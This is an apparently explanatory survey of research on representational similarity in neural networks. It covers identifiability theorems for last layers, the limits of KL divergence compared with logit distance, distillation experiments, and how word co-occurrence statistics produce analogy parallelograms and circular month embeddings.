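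In trained models, the components of the embeddings that have no effect on predictions don't seem to vary much. Researchers often study embeddings with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and find regular patterns such as parallel lines between related words. If the components that don't affect predictions varied wildly, the analysis would mostly pick out those components and miss the patterns. Marconato and colleagues conclude that the distortions must be small in the models where such patterns appear. Their theorem doesn't explain why, but they suggest that those models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture or the training algorithm favours tidier solutions.

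### Early experiments

Roeder and colleagues tested their theorem on four kinds of network. In the simplest demonstration, they trained two small language models on a large collection of sentences, using two-dimensional vectors that could be plotted. The two plots looked different, but a linear map fitted afterwards aligned them.

They designed the second experiment to meet every assumption. The inputs were random points in a plane, padded with 20 dimensions of noise, and the task was to sort them into 18 classes arranged around the centre. To ensure that a perfect solution existed, they first trained one network on the task, then used its answers as labels to train two new networks of the same architecture. With a last layer of width 2, the diversity condition requires only three classes, and the task had 18. After about 4,000 training steps, CCA found a linear map that aligned the two new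 networks' representations almost completely.

The third experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Given a patch from the top half of a photograph, a network had to pick out the matching patch from the bottom half among many decoys. Its representations had 64 dimensions. Independently trained networks became more linearly similar as training went on, and they also ended up more similar when they had more data or more hidden units (from 64 to 8,192). The theorem does not apply to partly trained networks, but these trends would be expected if better-trained and larger networks come closer to making the same predictions.

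For the fourth, the team fed about 2,000 sentences to the four published sizes of GPT-2 and compared every pair of models at the last layer and at three earlier layers. They first reduced each representation to its 16, 64, 256 or 768 directions of greatest variation, to keep noise from inflating the scores, and then applied CCA. The correlations between models were much higher at the last layer than at the earlier ones.

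This fits the theory but isn't a strict test of it. The four models have different widths, which the 2020 theorem doesn't allow, and they don't make the same predictions. The comparison also keeps the directions of greatest variation, which may not be the ones that affect the predictions. And the theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, so an equally close match there wouldn't have contradicted it.

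### Would trained models meet the assumptions?

The theorem assumes only that two models of the right form share a vocabulary and make identical predictions. Applying it to trained networks requires a reason to expect identical predictions, which Marconato and colleagues provide. If both models can represent the true distribution of text, and training brings both to the global optimum (the best possible value of the training objective), then both must match the true distribution and therefore each other. Both assumptions are doubtful for real models.

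Width limits a model's capacity because the table of log-ratios in a model of width d has rank at most d. Nobody knows whether the table for human language has a rank that low. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that their models, given enough width, can approximate arbitrarily closely any distribution that is positive everywhere. Marconato and colleagues think something similar may hold for next-token prediction, but an exact match may be impossible at any finite width.

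A separate problem is that the softmax prevents any model of this form from matching the true distribution exactly. An exponential is never zero, so these models give every token some probability in every context, but some sequences of tokens never occur in real text. A model can bring an impossible token's probability closer to zero by making its logit more negative, but the probability never reaches zero, however long the training lasts.

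Training may also stop well short of the best solution. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge this but set aside problems such as local optima, where no small change to the weights helps, though a better solution exists farther away.

Models from different developers usually split text into different tokens, so there is no common list of predictions to compare. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version of their theorem holds for the tokens that both models' vocabularies share.

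Even two models with the same vocabulary never agree exactly. This matters because Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal predictions need not imply a nearly linear relation between the models' representations, at least when one measures closeness by the quantity that training normally minimizes.

The theorem applies to any set of contexts on which the two models' predictions agree exactly, because the proof treats each context separately and arrives at the same matrix A every time. If two models agreed exactly on news articles but disagreed on computer code, A would still relate their embeddings for the news articles.

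### Any route to the last layer

The proof does not depend on how a model computes f(x). Marconato and colleagues treat f as an arbitrary function that assigns a vector to each context, and Khemakhem and colleagues note that their conditions "abstract away the architecture of the networks." One could replace all the layers of a language model below the last with a lookup table that lists f(x) for every context x. The embeddings, the predictions and the theorem's conclusion would stay the same, even though the replaced layers would no longer perform any computation to compare with another model's.

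Roeder and colleagues explain this limitation by distinguishing functions from parameters. Exchanging two hidden neurons, along with their connections, changes a network's weights but not its function, so predictions can determine the functions f and g up to a linear map, but not the weights. Models with the same predictions can also differ in more important ways, such as the method they use. For example, two models might complete "347 + 586 =" with the same probabilities, even though one adds column by column and carries the ones while the other estimates the rough size of the sum and works out its last digit separately. Their last-layer vectors would still be related as the theorem describes. Similarly, the two XOR networks had identical outputs, but no function could match their hidden layers.

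If two models satisfy the assumptions and make identical predictions, their last layers must be linearly related. Finding that relationship therefore adds no evidence that their earlier layers compute in the same way. Evidence of a shared algorithm has to come from those earlier layers, where similarity is harder to guarantee. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) offers a result for them, but it depends on how much the layers that follow stretch or compress differences between inputs.

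## Nearly identical predictions, and layers below the last

If two models make identical predictions, a linear map connects their last layers. This theorem doesn't cover independently trained models, whose predictions are never identical, or earlier layers, where most of a network's computation takes place. Researchers have tried to extend it to both cases, with mixed results. Ordinary training doesn't seem to bring predictions close enough in the sense the extension requires, and the guarantee for earlier layers is strongest for networks whose later layers do very little.

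### What a small KL divergence leaves open

Researchers usually measure the gap between two models' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In one context x it is

KL = Σ p(y | x) × log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

where the sum runs over every token y. The average over contexts is zero only if the models predict identically. Training pushes down a quantity of this kind, because a model's expected loss equals the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, plus a constant that the model can't change.

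The KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so unlikely tokens contribute little to it. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. The logarithms differ by 6.9, but the disagreement adds only about 0.000006 to the KL divergence. In the proof of the exact theorem, however, the embedding f(x) was U⁻¹ times a list of log-ratios, which are not weighted by probability, so a change of 6.9 in one entry can move the embedding a long way.

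Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even though no linear map matches their embeddings. They construct such a pair by giving all the unembeddings in the first model the same length ρ but different directions. Each context's embedding is closest in direction to the unembedding of the token the model predicts, so the embeddings form one cluster per token. For the second model, they permute the unembeddings among the tokens and move each cluster with its token, keeping the same lengths and angles. Every context still has the same top token, but the clusters have new neighbours.

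Four tokens in a plane are enough to show the effect. In the first model, the unembeddings of A, B, C and D point north, east, south and west. Each token has equally many contexts, whose embeddings have length 1 and point in the same direction as the token's unembedding. The second model swaps the directions of A and B, along with those of their contexts. A and C are opposite in the first model but at a right angle in the second, so no linear map can take the first model's representations to the second's, because linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite. CCA finds one direction that matches perfectly, which separates A and B from C and D, and another that doesn't match at all, so the mean score is 0.5.

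With ρ = 3, both models give the top token a probability of 91%, and the KL divergence is 0.13. With ρ = 10, they give it 99.99%, and the KL divergence falls to 0.00045. The models' predictions differ only in which of the other tokens is least likely, and the total probability of those tokens shrinks as ρ grows. The embeddings haven't changed, so the CCA score is still 0.5.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of models that match even less well:

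| Unembedding length ρ | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The same construction works for the training loss if a dataset has only one right answer for each input, as most collections of labelled images do. Two models can then both get arbitrarily close to zero loss and still have embeddings that are not related by any linear map.

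Text is less extreme, because many contexts have several plausible continuations. If two tokens are both likely, the KL divergence penalises a disagreement about the ratio of their probabilities. But a few plausible tokens don't determine a whole embedding. If a dozen tokens are plausible in some context and the model has a width of 768, the probabilities of those tokens fix eleven log-ratios, and so at most eleven of the embedding's dimensions. The other 757 or more dimensions affect only ratios that involve unlikely tokens, which barely affect the KL divergence.

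### Similar losses in trained classifiers

The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, but not that training produces them. To look for the effect in practice, Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier with a two-dimensional last layer on CIFAR-10. The images of each class formed a cluster, and trucks were next to automobiles in run after run. But in one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. These two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA of only 0.55.

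The reshuffled clusters resemble the construction, but the networks' predictions were not close. The KL divergence between them was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, nearly as large as the losses themselves. A divergence of 1.13 means that the first network's probabilities are about three times the second's, on a geometric average weighted by the first's. The two networks evidently reached the same loss by making different mistakes. The pair therefore shows that similar performance doesn't guarantee similar representations, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. The two-dimensional last layer may also exaggerate the problem, since ten clusters arranged around a centre have only two neighbours each.

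In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to sort points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, each consisting of a slice of a circle and the slice opposite. They trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per hidden layer, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. The last layer always had two dimensions. As the hidden layers widened, both the predictions and the representations became more alike on average, and their similarity varied less from pair to pair. This fits the trend that Roeder and colleagues had found with larger networks. Neither theorem explains the trend, since neither includes hidden width.

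### Logit distance

A different measure of closeness does guarantee similar representations. The 2025 paper proposed one that compares how the two models' log-probabilities vary, but its guarantee is empty unless the distance is below 1/(2d) for a last layer of width d, and the CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced it with something simpler. Let u(x) be the list of a model's logits in context x, shifted so that they average zero. The logit distance δ between two models is given by

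δ² = the average over contexts of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

This measure sums the squared differences between the two models' logits over the vocabulary, then averages over contexts. Unlike the KL divergence, it counts every token equally. For the four-token models, δ is √2 × ρ, so it rises from 4.2 to 14.1 as ρ goes from 3 to 10, while the KL divergence falls.

The main result is a lower bound on the match between the embeddings:

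mean CCA ≥ 1 − δ² / (d × μ)

Here d is the width of the last layer. If every direction in the embedding space affects the logits, μ is the variance of the logits across contexts in the direction where they vary least. A small μ weakens the bound, because the models can differ in that direction with little effect on their logits. In the four-token example, δ² is 2ρ², d is 2 and μ is ρ², so for any ρ the bound guarantees only that the CCA score is at least 0, while the true score is 0.5.

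Models with a small logit distance also have a small KL divergence, since δ² is always at least twice as large. Going the other way requires a floor under the probabilities. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ in every context, with τ below 1/3, then

δ² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

For a language model, this factor is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, or 0.00002, because the probabilities add up to 1. The square of its logarithm is about 117, so the factor is at least 4 × 117 / 0.00002, or about 23 million. Only a model that gives every token the same probability in every context would reach this minimum, and it would be useless. If the least likely token has a probability of one in ten billion, the factor is about 21 trillion.

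The bound is therefore informative only when the KL divergence is about as small as τ. Nielsen and colleagues also proved that no proof can remove the dependence on τ, apart from the logarithmic part. A low KL divergence between two language models gives almost no guarantee that a linear map matches their last layers.

### Distillation experiments

The two measures lead to different predictions about distillation, in which a "student" network is trained to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Students normally minimise the KL divergence from the teacher. Nielsen and colleagues compared these students with others that minimised the squared differences between logits. They used three datasets: synthetic points in a plane (7 classes), CIFAR-100 photographs (100 classes), and SUB, a set of artificially generated bird images (33 classes). For each dataset, they trained five teachers and five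 students per teacher.

They measured the match by mean CCA and by their own score, the linear identifiability dissimilarity. In the exact theorem, any suitable choice of pivot and other tokens gives the same matrix A. If the predictions differ, different choices give different matrices, and the new score averages the error in f(x) = A f′(x) over all of them. It is zero only when the models predict identically. But CCA can be 1 for both the embeddings and the unembeddings even when the models predict differently, because it fits the two linear maps separately and they needn't compensate for each other.

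| Dataset | Student minimises | Accuracy | Mean CCA | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.580 | 49.5 |
| Synthetic | squared logit differences | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.515 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | squared logit differences | 49.3% | 0.763 | 0.66 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 | 3,100 |
| SUB | squared logit differences | 92% | 0.99 | 1.6 |

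The difference matters for anyone who wants to read a network's internals. Each bird image also had an attribute, such as the colour of the crest, with 33 possible values. A linear classifier could read these attributes from the teachers' embeddings with 92% accuracy. For students that minimised KL divergence, the accuracy was 6%, close to the 3% expected from guessing, although these students classified the birds slightly better than their teachers did. Attribute accuracy was 72% for students trained on squared logit differences and 75% for those trained on absolute differences.

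Some of the gap between the two groups of students may come from optimisation. On the synthetic data and SUB, the students trained on logits also reached a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so the KL students had not done as well as they could on their own objective. CIFAR-100 may be the fairer test, since Nielsen and colleagues mention no such reversal there, and the gap in CCA is smaller on that dataset. They ran no experiments on language models, and training a student to copy a teacher is different from training two networks independently on data.

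Matching logits has a cost, too. If the teacher's logits for unlikely tokens are mostly noise, a student that reproduces them learns the noise.

Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers find linear similarity between networks trained with the usual loss. If low KL divergence doesn't guarantee this similarity, something else must contribute. They suggest the dynamics of early training as one candidate. Braun and colleagues' work on linear networks suggests another, a pressure towards small weights.

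### Two kinds of identifiability

The most general result so far for earlier layers is in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, by Walter Nelson and colleagues. The paper distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run that reaches the lowest possible loss yields the same representation, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if every such run recovers the true factors that generated the data. For example, if someone fits a straight line to plentiful data from a curve, the slope is statistically identifiable because every fit gives the same slope, but the curve is not structurally identifiable because no fit recovers it.

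The statistical kind is enough to explain why two networks match. The structural kind implies the statistical kind, because two networks that both recover the truth must match each other, but it requires assumptions about the world as well as the network. Nelson and colleagues assume that independent factors generate the data through a process that roughly preserves distances, and that the network reconstructs its input perfectly. They tested the idea on simulated scenes and robot images using plain autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. They scored how well each learned coordinate tracked a single true factor. Applying independent component analysis raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three more specialised methods.

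Exact agreement is too much to expect, so near-identifiability allows some error. A representation is nearly identifiable with error ε if, for any two networks f and f′ that reach the lowest loss, some allowed transformation h brings f′(x) within a distance ε of f(x) for essentially every input x. This relaxes only the match between representations. The theorem for earlier layers still assumes that the two networks' outputs agree exactly, so the problem with KL divergence remains.

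### From the output back to an earlier layer

Cut a network in two at some layer. The encoder f computes that layer from the input, and the decoder g computes the output from that layer. Nelson and colleagues require the decoder to be smooth, to send different vectors to different outputs, and to be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it neither stretches nor shrinks small distances too much:

‖z − z′‖ / (1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L) × ‖z − z′‖

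for any two nearby vectors z and z′ in the layer. If L = 0, the decoder preserves distances exactly. If L = 1, it can double or halve them. The layer's vectors must also fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Under these conditions, if two networks have the same outputs, a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift, or a combination of them) matches their chosen layers with an error of at most

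ε = c × √(2L + L²) × Δ

Here Δ is the diameter of the region that the vectors fill, and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

The argument builds a map from the first network's vectors to the second's. The map applies the first network's decoder to an input's vector to get the output, then runs the second network's decoder backwards on that output. Because the two networks' outputs agree, the result is the second network's vector for the same input. Each step changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the map changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)², which is 1 + 2L + L². A map that preserves all distances exactly must be a rigid motion. An older theorem in geometry shows that a map that nearly preserves distances must be near a rigid motion, and the square root comes from that theorem's bound.

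The square root makes the error grow very quickly at first. In three dimensions, c is about 18.8:

| L | √(2L + L²) | Bound on the error, in diameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 33 |

An error as large as the whole region means the representations barely match. The bound falls below one diameter only if the decoder changes distances by no more than about 0.14%, and below a tenth of a diameter only if it changes them by no more than about 0.0014%. The constant c also grows with the number of dimensions, and real layers have hundreds or thousands. As stated, the bound therefore guarantees nothing about most networks in use. Networks may still match better when their decoders distort distances less, as the bound suggests.

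### Tests on autoencoders and pretrained models

Nelson and colleagues checked the trend on autoencoders for handwritten digits. The decoders had weights that preserve distances and three layers of "leaky" relu units, which multiply negative numbers by a fraction α instead of replacing them with zero. The value of 1 + L is then at most 1/α³. With α = 1 the network is linear and L = 0, while α = 0.5 allows distances to change by a factor of up to eight. Across pairs of autoencoders with different seeds, those with less distortion matched more closely after a rigid motion, as the theory predicts.

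They also compared published models, expressing the average error as a share of the region's diameter. After the best rigid motion and rescaling, the error was 15% for two copies of the language model Pythia-160M, 21% for two ResNet-18 image classifiers, and 10% to 11% for two pairs of masked autoencoders, which fill in hidden parts of their input. When any linear map was allowed, the errors fell to 13%, 17.5%, and 4% to 5%, respectively.

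These results fit the theory best for the masked autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues call the alignment of the language models excellent, but its error is about three times that of the autoencoders. Reordering Pythia's neurons and flipping their signs already brought the error down to 22%, so the best linear map removed less than half of the remaining error. Nelson and colleagues presented the Pythia comparison as a test of Roeder and colleagues' theorem about the last layer, so it offers little evidence about the earlier layers of language models. Nobody measured L in any of these models. Nelson and colleagues say their main limitation is that this condition is hard to test, and argue instead that common training techniques tend to keep distances roughly constant from layer to layer.

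They also tried to match networks without comparing them directly. They ran independent component analysis on each network separately to find axes along which the activations are as independent as possible. If this works well in both networks, only the order and signs of the axes remain to be matched. The best rigid motion matched the networks better than reordering neurons did, and independent component analysis achieved 59% of that improvement for one pair of masked autoencoders, but only 25% for Pythia.

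The extension to GPT-style models also has a gap. It treats the last layer as the output, but identical predictions determine that layer only up to a linear map, which can stretch distances, as it did when a right angle became 45 degrees. The proof inverts one decoder, and this step requires the two outputs to be equal, so the bound would need another term to account for the stretching.

### Decoders that merge

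The theorem doesn't apply to the two XOR networks, which gave the same outputs from different hidden layers, because their output layers aren't invertible. Network A's output layer maps the hidden vectors (0, 0) and (2, 1) both to 0, and network B's maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) both to 1. The bi-Lipschitz condition also fails, even for nearby points, because A's output doesn't change along the direction (2, 1), and no finite L allows a nonzero distance to shrink to zero.

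Altering A's output layer slightly so that it gave the two vectors different outputs would not help either. The vectors are √5, or about 2.2, apart, so if their outputs differed by 0.01, L would have to be at least 223, and √(2L + L²) would be about 224. This condition would no longer rule out the theorem, but the theorem's bound would be useless.

Networks normally merge some distinct inputs. A classifier maps many different pictures of cats to nearly the same output, and a ReLU unit maps all negative numbers to zero. A language model can also drop details of the text that no longer help predict the next token. Autoencoders are an exception because they have to reconstruct their whole input, so they can't merge much.

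If the conditions held at every layer of two equally deep networks, with a very small L, the networks would pass through nearly the same representations in the same order. That would be much better evidence of a shared algorithm than a match at the last layer alone. But if a layer has as many dimensions as the output, a decoder with L = 0 can only rotate, reflect and shift the vectors it receives. The theorem therefore guarantees a close match only where the later layers have almost nothing left to compute.

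## How word co-occurrence statistics fix the shape of representations

The identifiability theorems start from two networks that make the same predictions, but another argument starts from the training data. If the statistics of the data determine which features are most useful, and training reliably finds those features, two networks trained on the same data should learn similar representations. The clearest results are for models simple enough that researchers can calculate the final representation directly from the data.

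### Deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied two-layer linear networks in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to list its properties. What it learns depends on a matrix that records how strongly each property goes with each item. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties, and its singular value measures its strength.

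Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as the rose's petals. The strongest mode covers what all four share. The next separates animals from plants, and the two weakest separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. The modes' singular values are in the ratio 2.6 : 1.7 : 1 : 1.

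Saxe and colleagues solved the equations of training exactly for networks that start with small random weights. Each mode grows along an S-shaped curve until it reaches its strength in the data, s, which takes time roughly proportional to 1/s. The network in the example would therefore separate animals from plants before it separated the canary from the salmon. At the end of training, an item's coordinate along each mode in the hidden layer is √s × v, where v is the item's value in that mode's pattern. Both s and v come from the data, and the starting weights affect only how the network rotates these coordinates.

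This result depends on the starting weights being small. When Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from large random weights, both learned the same map from items to properties, but the similarities between items in their hidden layers differed. Two networks trained from small weights had different individual neurons but almost the same similarities between items. So the data fix the representation only if training keeps the weights small, the same condition that Braun and colleagues' work suggested.

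Two such networks also share their computation, because the rotation that matches their hidden layers matches their weight matrices too. But linear networks with one hidden layer can't differ much in the algorithms they use.

### Word vectors from co-occurrence

Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives every word one fixed vector, called its word embedding. It learns these vectors only from which words appear near each other in text.

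Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear together within a short stretch of text. If the words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from this:

PMI(i, j) = log [Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)]

If "ski" and "December" appear together three times as often as chance would produce, their PMI is log 3, or about 1.10.

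Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec would ideally make the dot product of two words' vectors equal to their PMI. But matching the whole PMI matrix takes far more dimensions than anyone uses, so the trained vectors can only approximate it. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which approximation a close relative of word2vec learns. They simplified the loss, used a single set of vectors for both words in a pair, and weighted the pairs so that errors on all of them count equally. Up to a constant, the loss then becomes proportional to

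‖WWᵀ − M\*‖²

Here W is a table with one row for each word's vector, and WWᵀ, called the Gram matrix, holds the dot products of all pairs of words. M\* is the normalised co-occurrence matrix:

M\*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

For "ski" and "December" this gives 1, close to the PMI of 1.10. The two measures differ most for words that never appear together, which have a PMI of minus infinity but an entry of −2 in M\*. This lower limit makes M\* much easier to approximate, because a few extreme entries can't dominate the fit.

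Training therefore fits word vectors of a given width d so that their dot products come as close as possible to M\*. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of M\*, which are lists of numbers, one per word, that change only in scale when multiplied by M\*. Each eigenvector's scaling factor is its eigenvalue, λ. One best solution uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and a word's coordinate for each is √λ times the word's number in that eigenvector. If no eigenvalues are tied at the cut-off, every other best solution is a rotation or reflection of this one.

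As in Saxe and colleagues' networks, a model trained from small initial weights learns the eigenvectors one at a time, strongest first. On about two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the strongest eigenvectors corresponded to recognisable topics. Karkada and colleagues found that the resulting vectors closely resembled word2vec's in how they developed during training and how well they performed on standard tests. The researchers can't determine which approximation a model learns when word pairs have arbitrary weights, so the case for word2vec itself rests on this resemblance.

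*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes a similar argument for models that predict the next token, describing concepts as principal components of the training data's statistics.

### Why analogies form parallelograms

Word2vec became famous for its analogies. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen", so the four vectors roughly form a parallelogram. The training objective doesn't directly reward this structure.

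Earlier papers found conditions on co-occurrence that would produce such parallelograms. For example, *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) proved that every pair in the analogy must have the same value of a modified PMI, and *Analogies Explained* (2019) derived the relation with explicit error terms. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why text might meet such conditions.

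Their model gives each word a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, written as +1 and −1. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest version, an attribute of strength s multiplies the chance of seeing two words together by 1 + s if they agree on it, and by 1 − s if they differ. The logarithm in the PMI turns this product into a sum over attributes:

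PMI = constant + Σ βₖ aₖbₖ, with βₖ = ½ log [(1 + sₖ) / (1 − sₖ)]

where aₖ and bₖ are the two words' values for attribute k. Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of two vectors whose coordinates are the words' attributes, each multiplied by √βₖ. If royalty has a strength of 0.6 and gender a strength of 0.5, the values of √β are 0.83 and 0.74:

| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
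| king | 0.83 | −0.74 |
| man | −0.83 | −0.74 |
| woman | −0.83 | 0.74 |
| queen | 0.83 | 0.74 |

King minus man plus woman gives exactly queen, and other strengths would give the same result. The logarithm is essential because without it, the co-occurrence matrix also has eigenvectors for products of attributes, which distort the parallelograms as the number of dimensions grows. Korchinski and colleagues found the same difference on Wikipedia, where vectors built from the logarithm completed more of a standard set of 19,544 analogies than vectors built from the raw ratio.

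The parallelograms also persist when much of the data is missing or noisy. In a version with 12 attributes, the team kept a random 15% of the possible words, which removed more than 97% of the matrix, and added noise to the rest. The analogies still worked very well. Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that real word embeddings can still complete analogies with pairs such as king and queen after all direct co-occurrences between the two words in each pair are removed. The model explains this because each word loses only one of its 2ᵈ entries (where d is now the number of attributes), which hardly changes the main eigenvectors.

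Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that real words are messier. "Bank" has several meanings, and some attributes form hierarchies, which the model leaves out.

### Months in a circle

Researchers have found that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain both with one assumption, which they call translation symmetry. How much more often than chance two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, so it is the same for January and March as for June and August.

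Four seasons are enough to see why this produces a circle. Suppose the entry in M\* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons, and 0.1 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it, shifted by one place. The numbers 1, 0, −1, 0 for winter, spring, summer and autumn form a wave with one cycle per year. Multiplying this wave by the matrix gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for winter, 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for spring, −0.9 for summer and 0 for autumn. This is 0.9 times the original wave, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. Shifting the wave by one season gives 0, 1, 0, −1, which is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

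Using these two waves as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in the order of the year. A third wave, 1, −1, 1, −1, has an eigenvalue of 0.3. As a third coordinate, it raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. The remaining eigenvector gives all four seasons the same number, so subtracting the average vector removes it.

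The same thing happens for any number of equally spaced points on a ring. When co-occurrence depends only on the interval, the matrix combines equal shifts forwards and backwards, and

cos(θ(m + r)) + cos(θ(m − r)) = 2 cos(θr) × cos(θm)

so the shifted waves add up to a rescaled copy of the original. These waves are called Fourier components. Saxe and colleagues had already found them in linear networks trained on artificial ring-shaped data.

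The sizes of the components depend on how fast co-occurrence falls with the interval. On Wikipedia the fall is roughly exponential for both months and years. For months, the component with n cycles per year then has an amplitude, apart from a factor common to all components, of

aₙ = √[2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)]

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls, on a scale where the whole year has length 2. Setting σ to 0.5, as an illustration, means that it falls by a factor of about 2.7 every three months. The formula is exact only in the limit of very many points around the ring, but Karkada and colleagues also give one for a finite number:

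| Cycles per year | Amplitude, many points | Amplitude, 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Slower waves have larger amplitudes, so a plot of the two strongest components shows a circle. The next two components trace a smaller circle twice a year, which appears as a wobble when the plot includes more dimensions.

### Years on a rippled curve

Historical years, unlike months, don't wrap around. The earliest year in a list has no earlier neighbours, so the rows of the matrix are no longer shifted copies of one another. Karkada and colleagues solved this case too, using special properties of the exponential. The components are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles over the range of years. With σ at 0.5 and the range again scaled to length 2, the first component completes about 0.73 of a cycle and the second about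 1.1.

The first component rises over most of the period and turns back slightly at both ends. The second peaks in the middle of the period and is low at both ends. Plotted against each other, they form an open loop with ripples from the faster waves. The theory also explains why researchers can estimate a year from these vectors with a simple weighted sum. A sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, and its squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the number of components used.

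In the embeddings from Wikipedia, the curve has kinks at the two world wars because the large amount of text about those years breaks the symmetry.

The pattern also holds for places. If co-occurrence between US states depends only on the distance between them, the strongest components should vary gradually across the map. Karkada and colleagues had to compute these components numerically because the states are unevenly spaced. They found broadly similar components in word embeddings and two larger models.

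### The comparison with language models

The word embeddings are a limited test of the theory, because Karkada and colleagues computed them directly from M\* instead of training a network. The embeddings' agreement with the theory shows that translation symmetry and exponential decay describe Wikipedia's co-occurrence statistics well. A large language model is a more demanding test, since the theory wasn't derived for one.

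They gave Gemma 2 2B, a transformer with two billion parameters, prompts such as "The month of the year is January". They found the circle of months and the rippled curve of years in the activations at the last token, and called the agreement with their predictions excellent. For the states, they also tested EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns texts into vectors.

The theory doesn't predict some of the structure. For example, Gemma splits years into separate digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors. For the states, the strongest component in Gemma 2 2B picked out two-token names, such as New York, and the team left it out of the comparison. In the word embeddings, "May" doesn't fit on the circle because it is also a common verb, so the team excluded it when finding the main components. The same distortion appears in Gemma when the month is given alone, but it fades from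 layer to layer when the month is in a sentence. A fixed word vector can't change with context like this.

The theory also usually gets the absolute size of the components wrong, though their relative sizes and frequencies look right. The simplest version assumes that M\* has no negative eigenvalues, but for Wikipedia text about half are negative.

Both larger models belong to the Gemma family, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether models from different developers would match one another. Autoencoders, a quite different kind of network, provide some further support. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained them on 1.6 million passages of text, each represented by which common words it contained. According to Karkada and colleagues, these nonlinear networks also learned to represent the months in a circle.

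### Erasing the months' co-occurrences

If the circle came only from how often months appear together, removing that information should destroy it. The abstract of the 2026 paper describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but Karkada and colleagues edited the matrix instead. They set each month pair's co-occurrence to the value expected by chance, which makes its entry in M\* zero, and left every other entry unchanged.

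With 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the vectors for the months still formed a circle in calendar order. Their dot products even came close to the erased co-occurrences.

The information survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" co-occurs with December and "beach" with August, so a month's co-occurrences with such words show where it falls in the year. Ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" weren't. In the theory, the eigenvalues for the seasons grow with the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only 12 × 12 entries, so a large enough seasonal vocabulary outweighs the edit.

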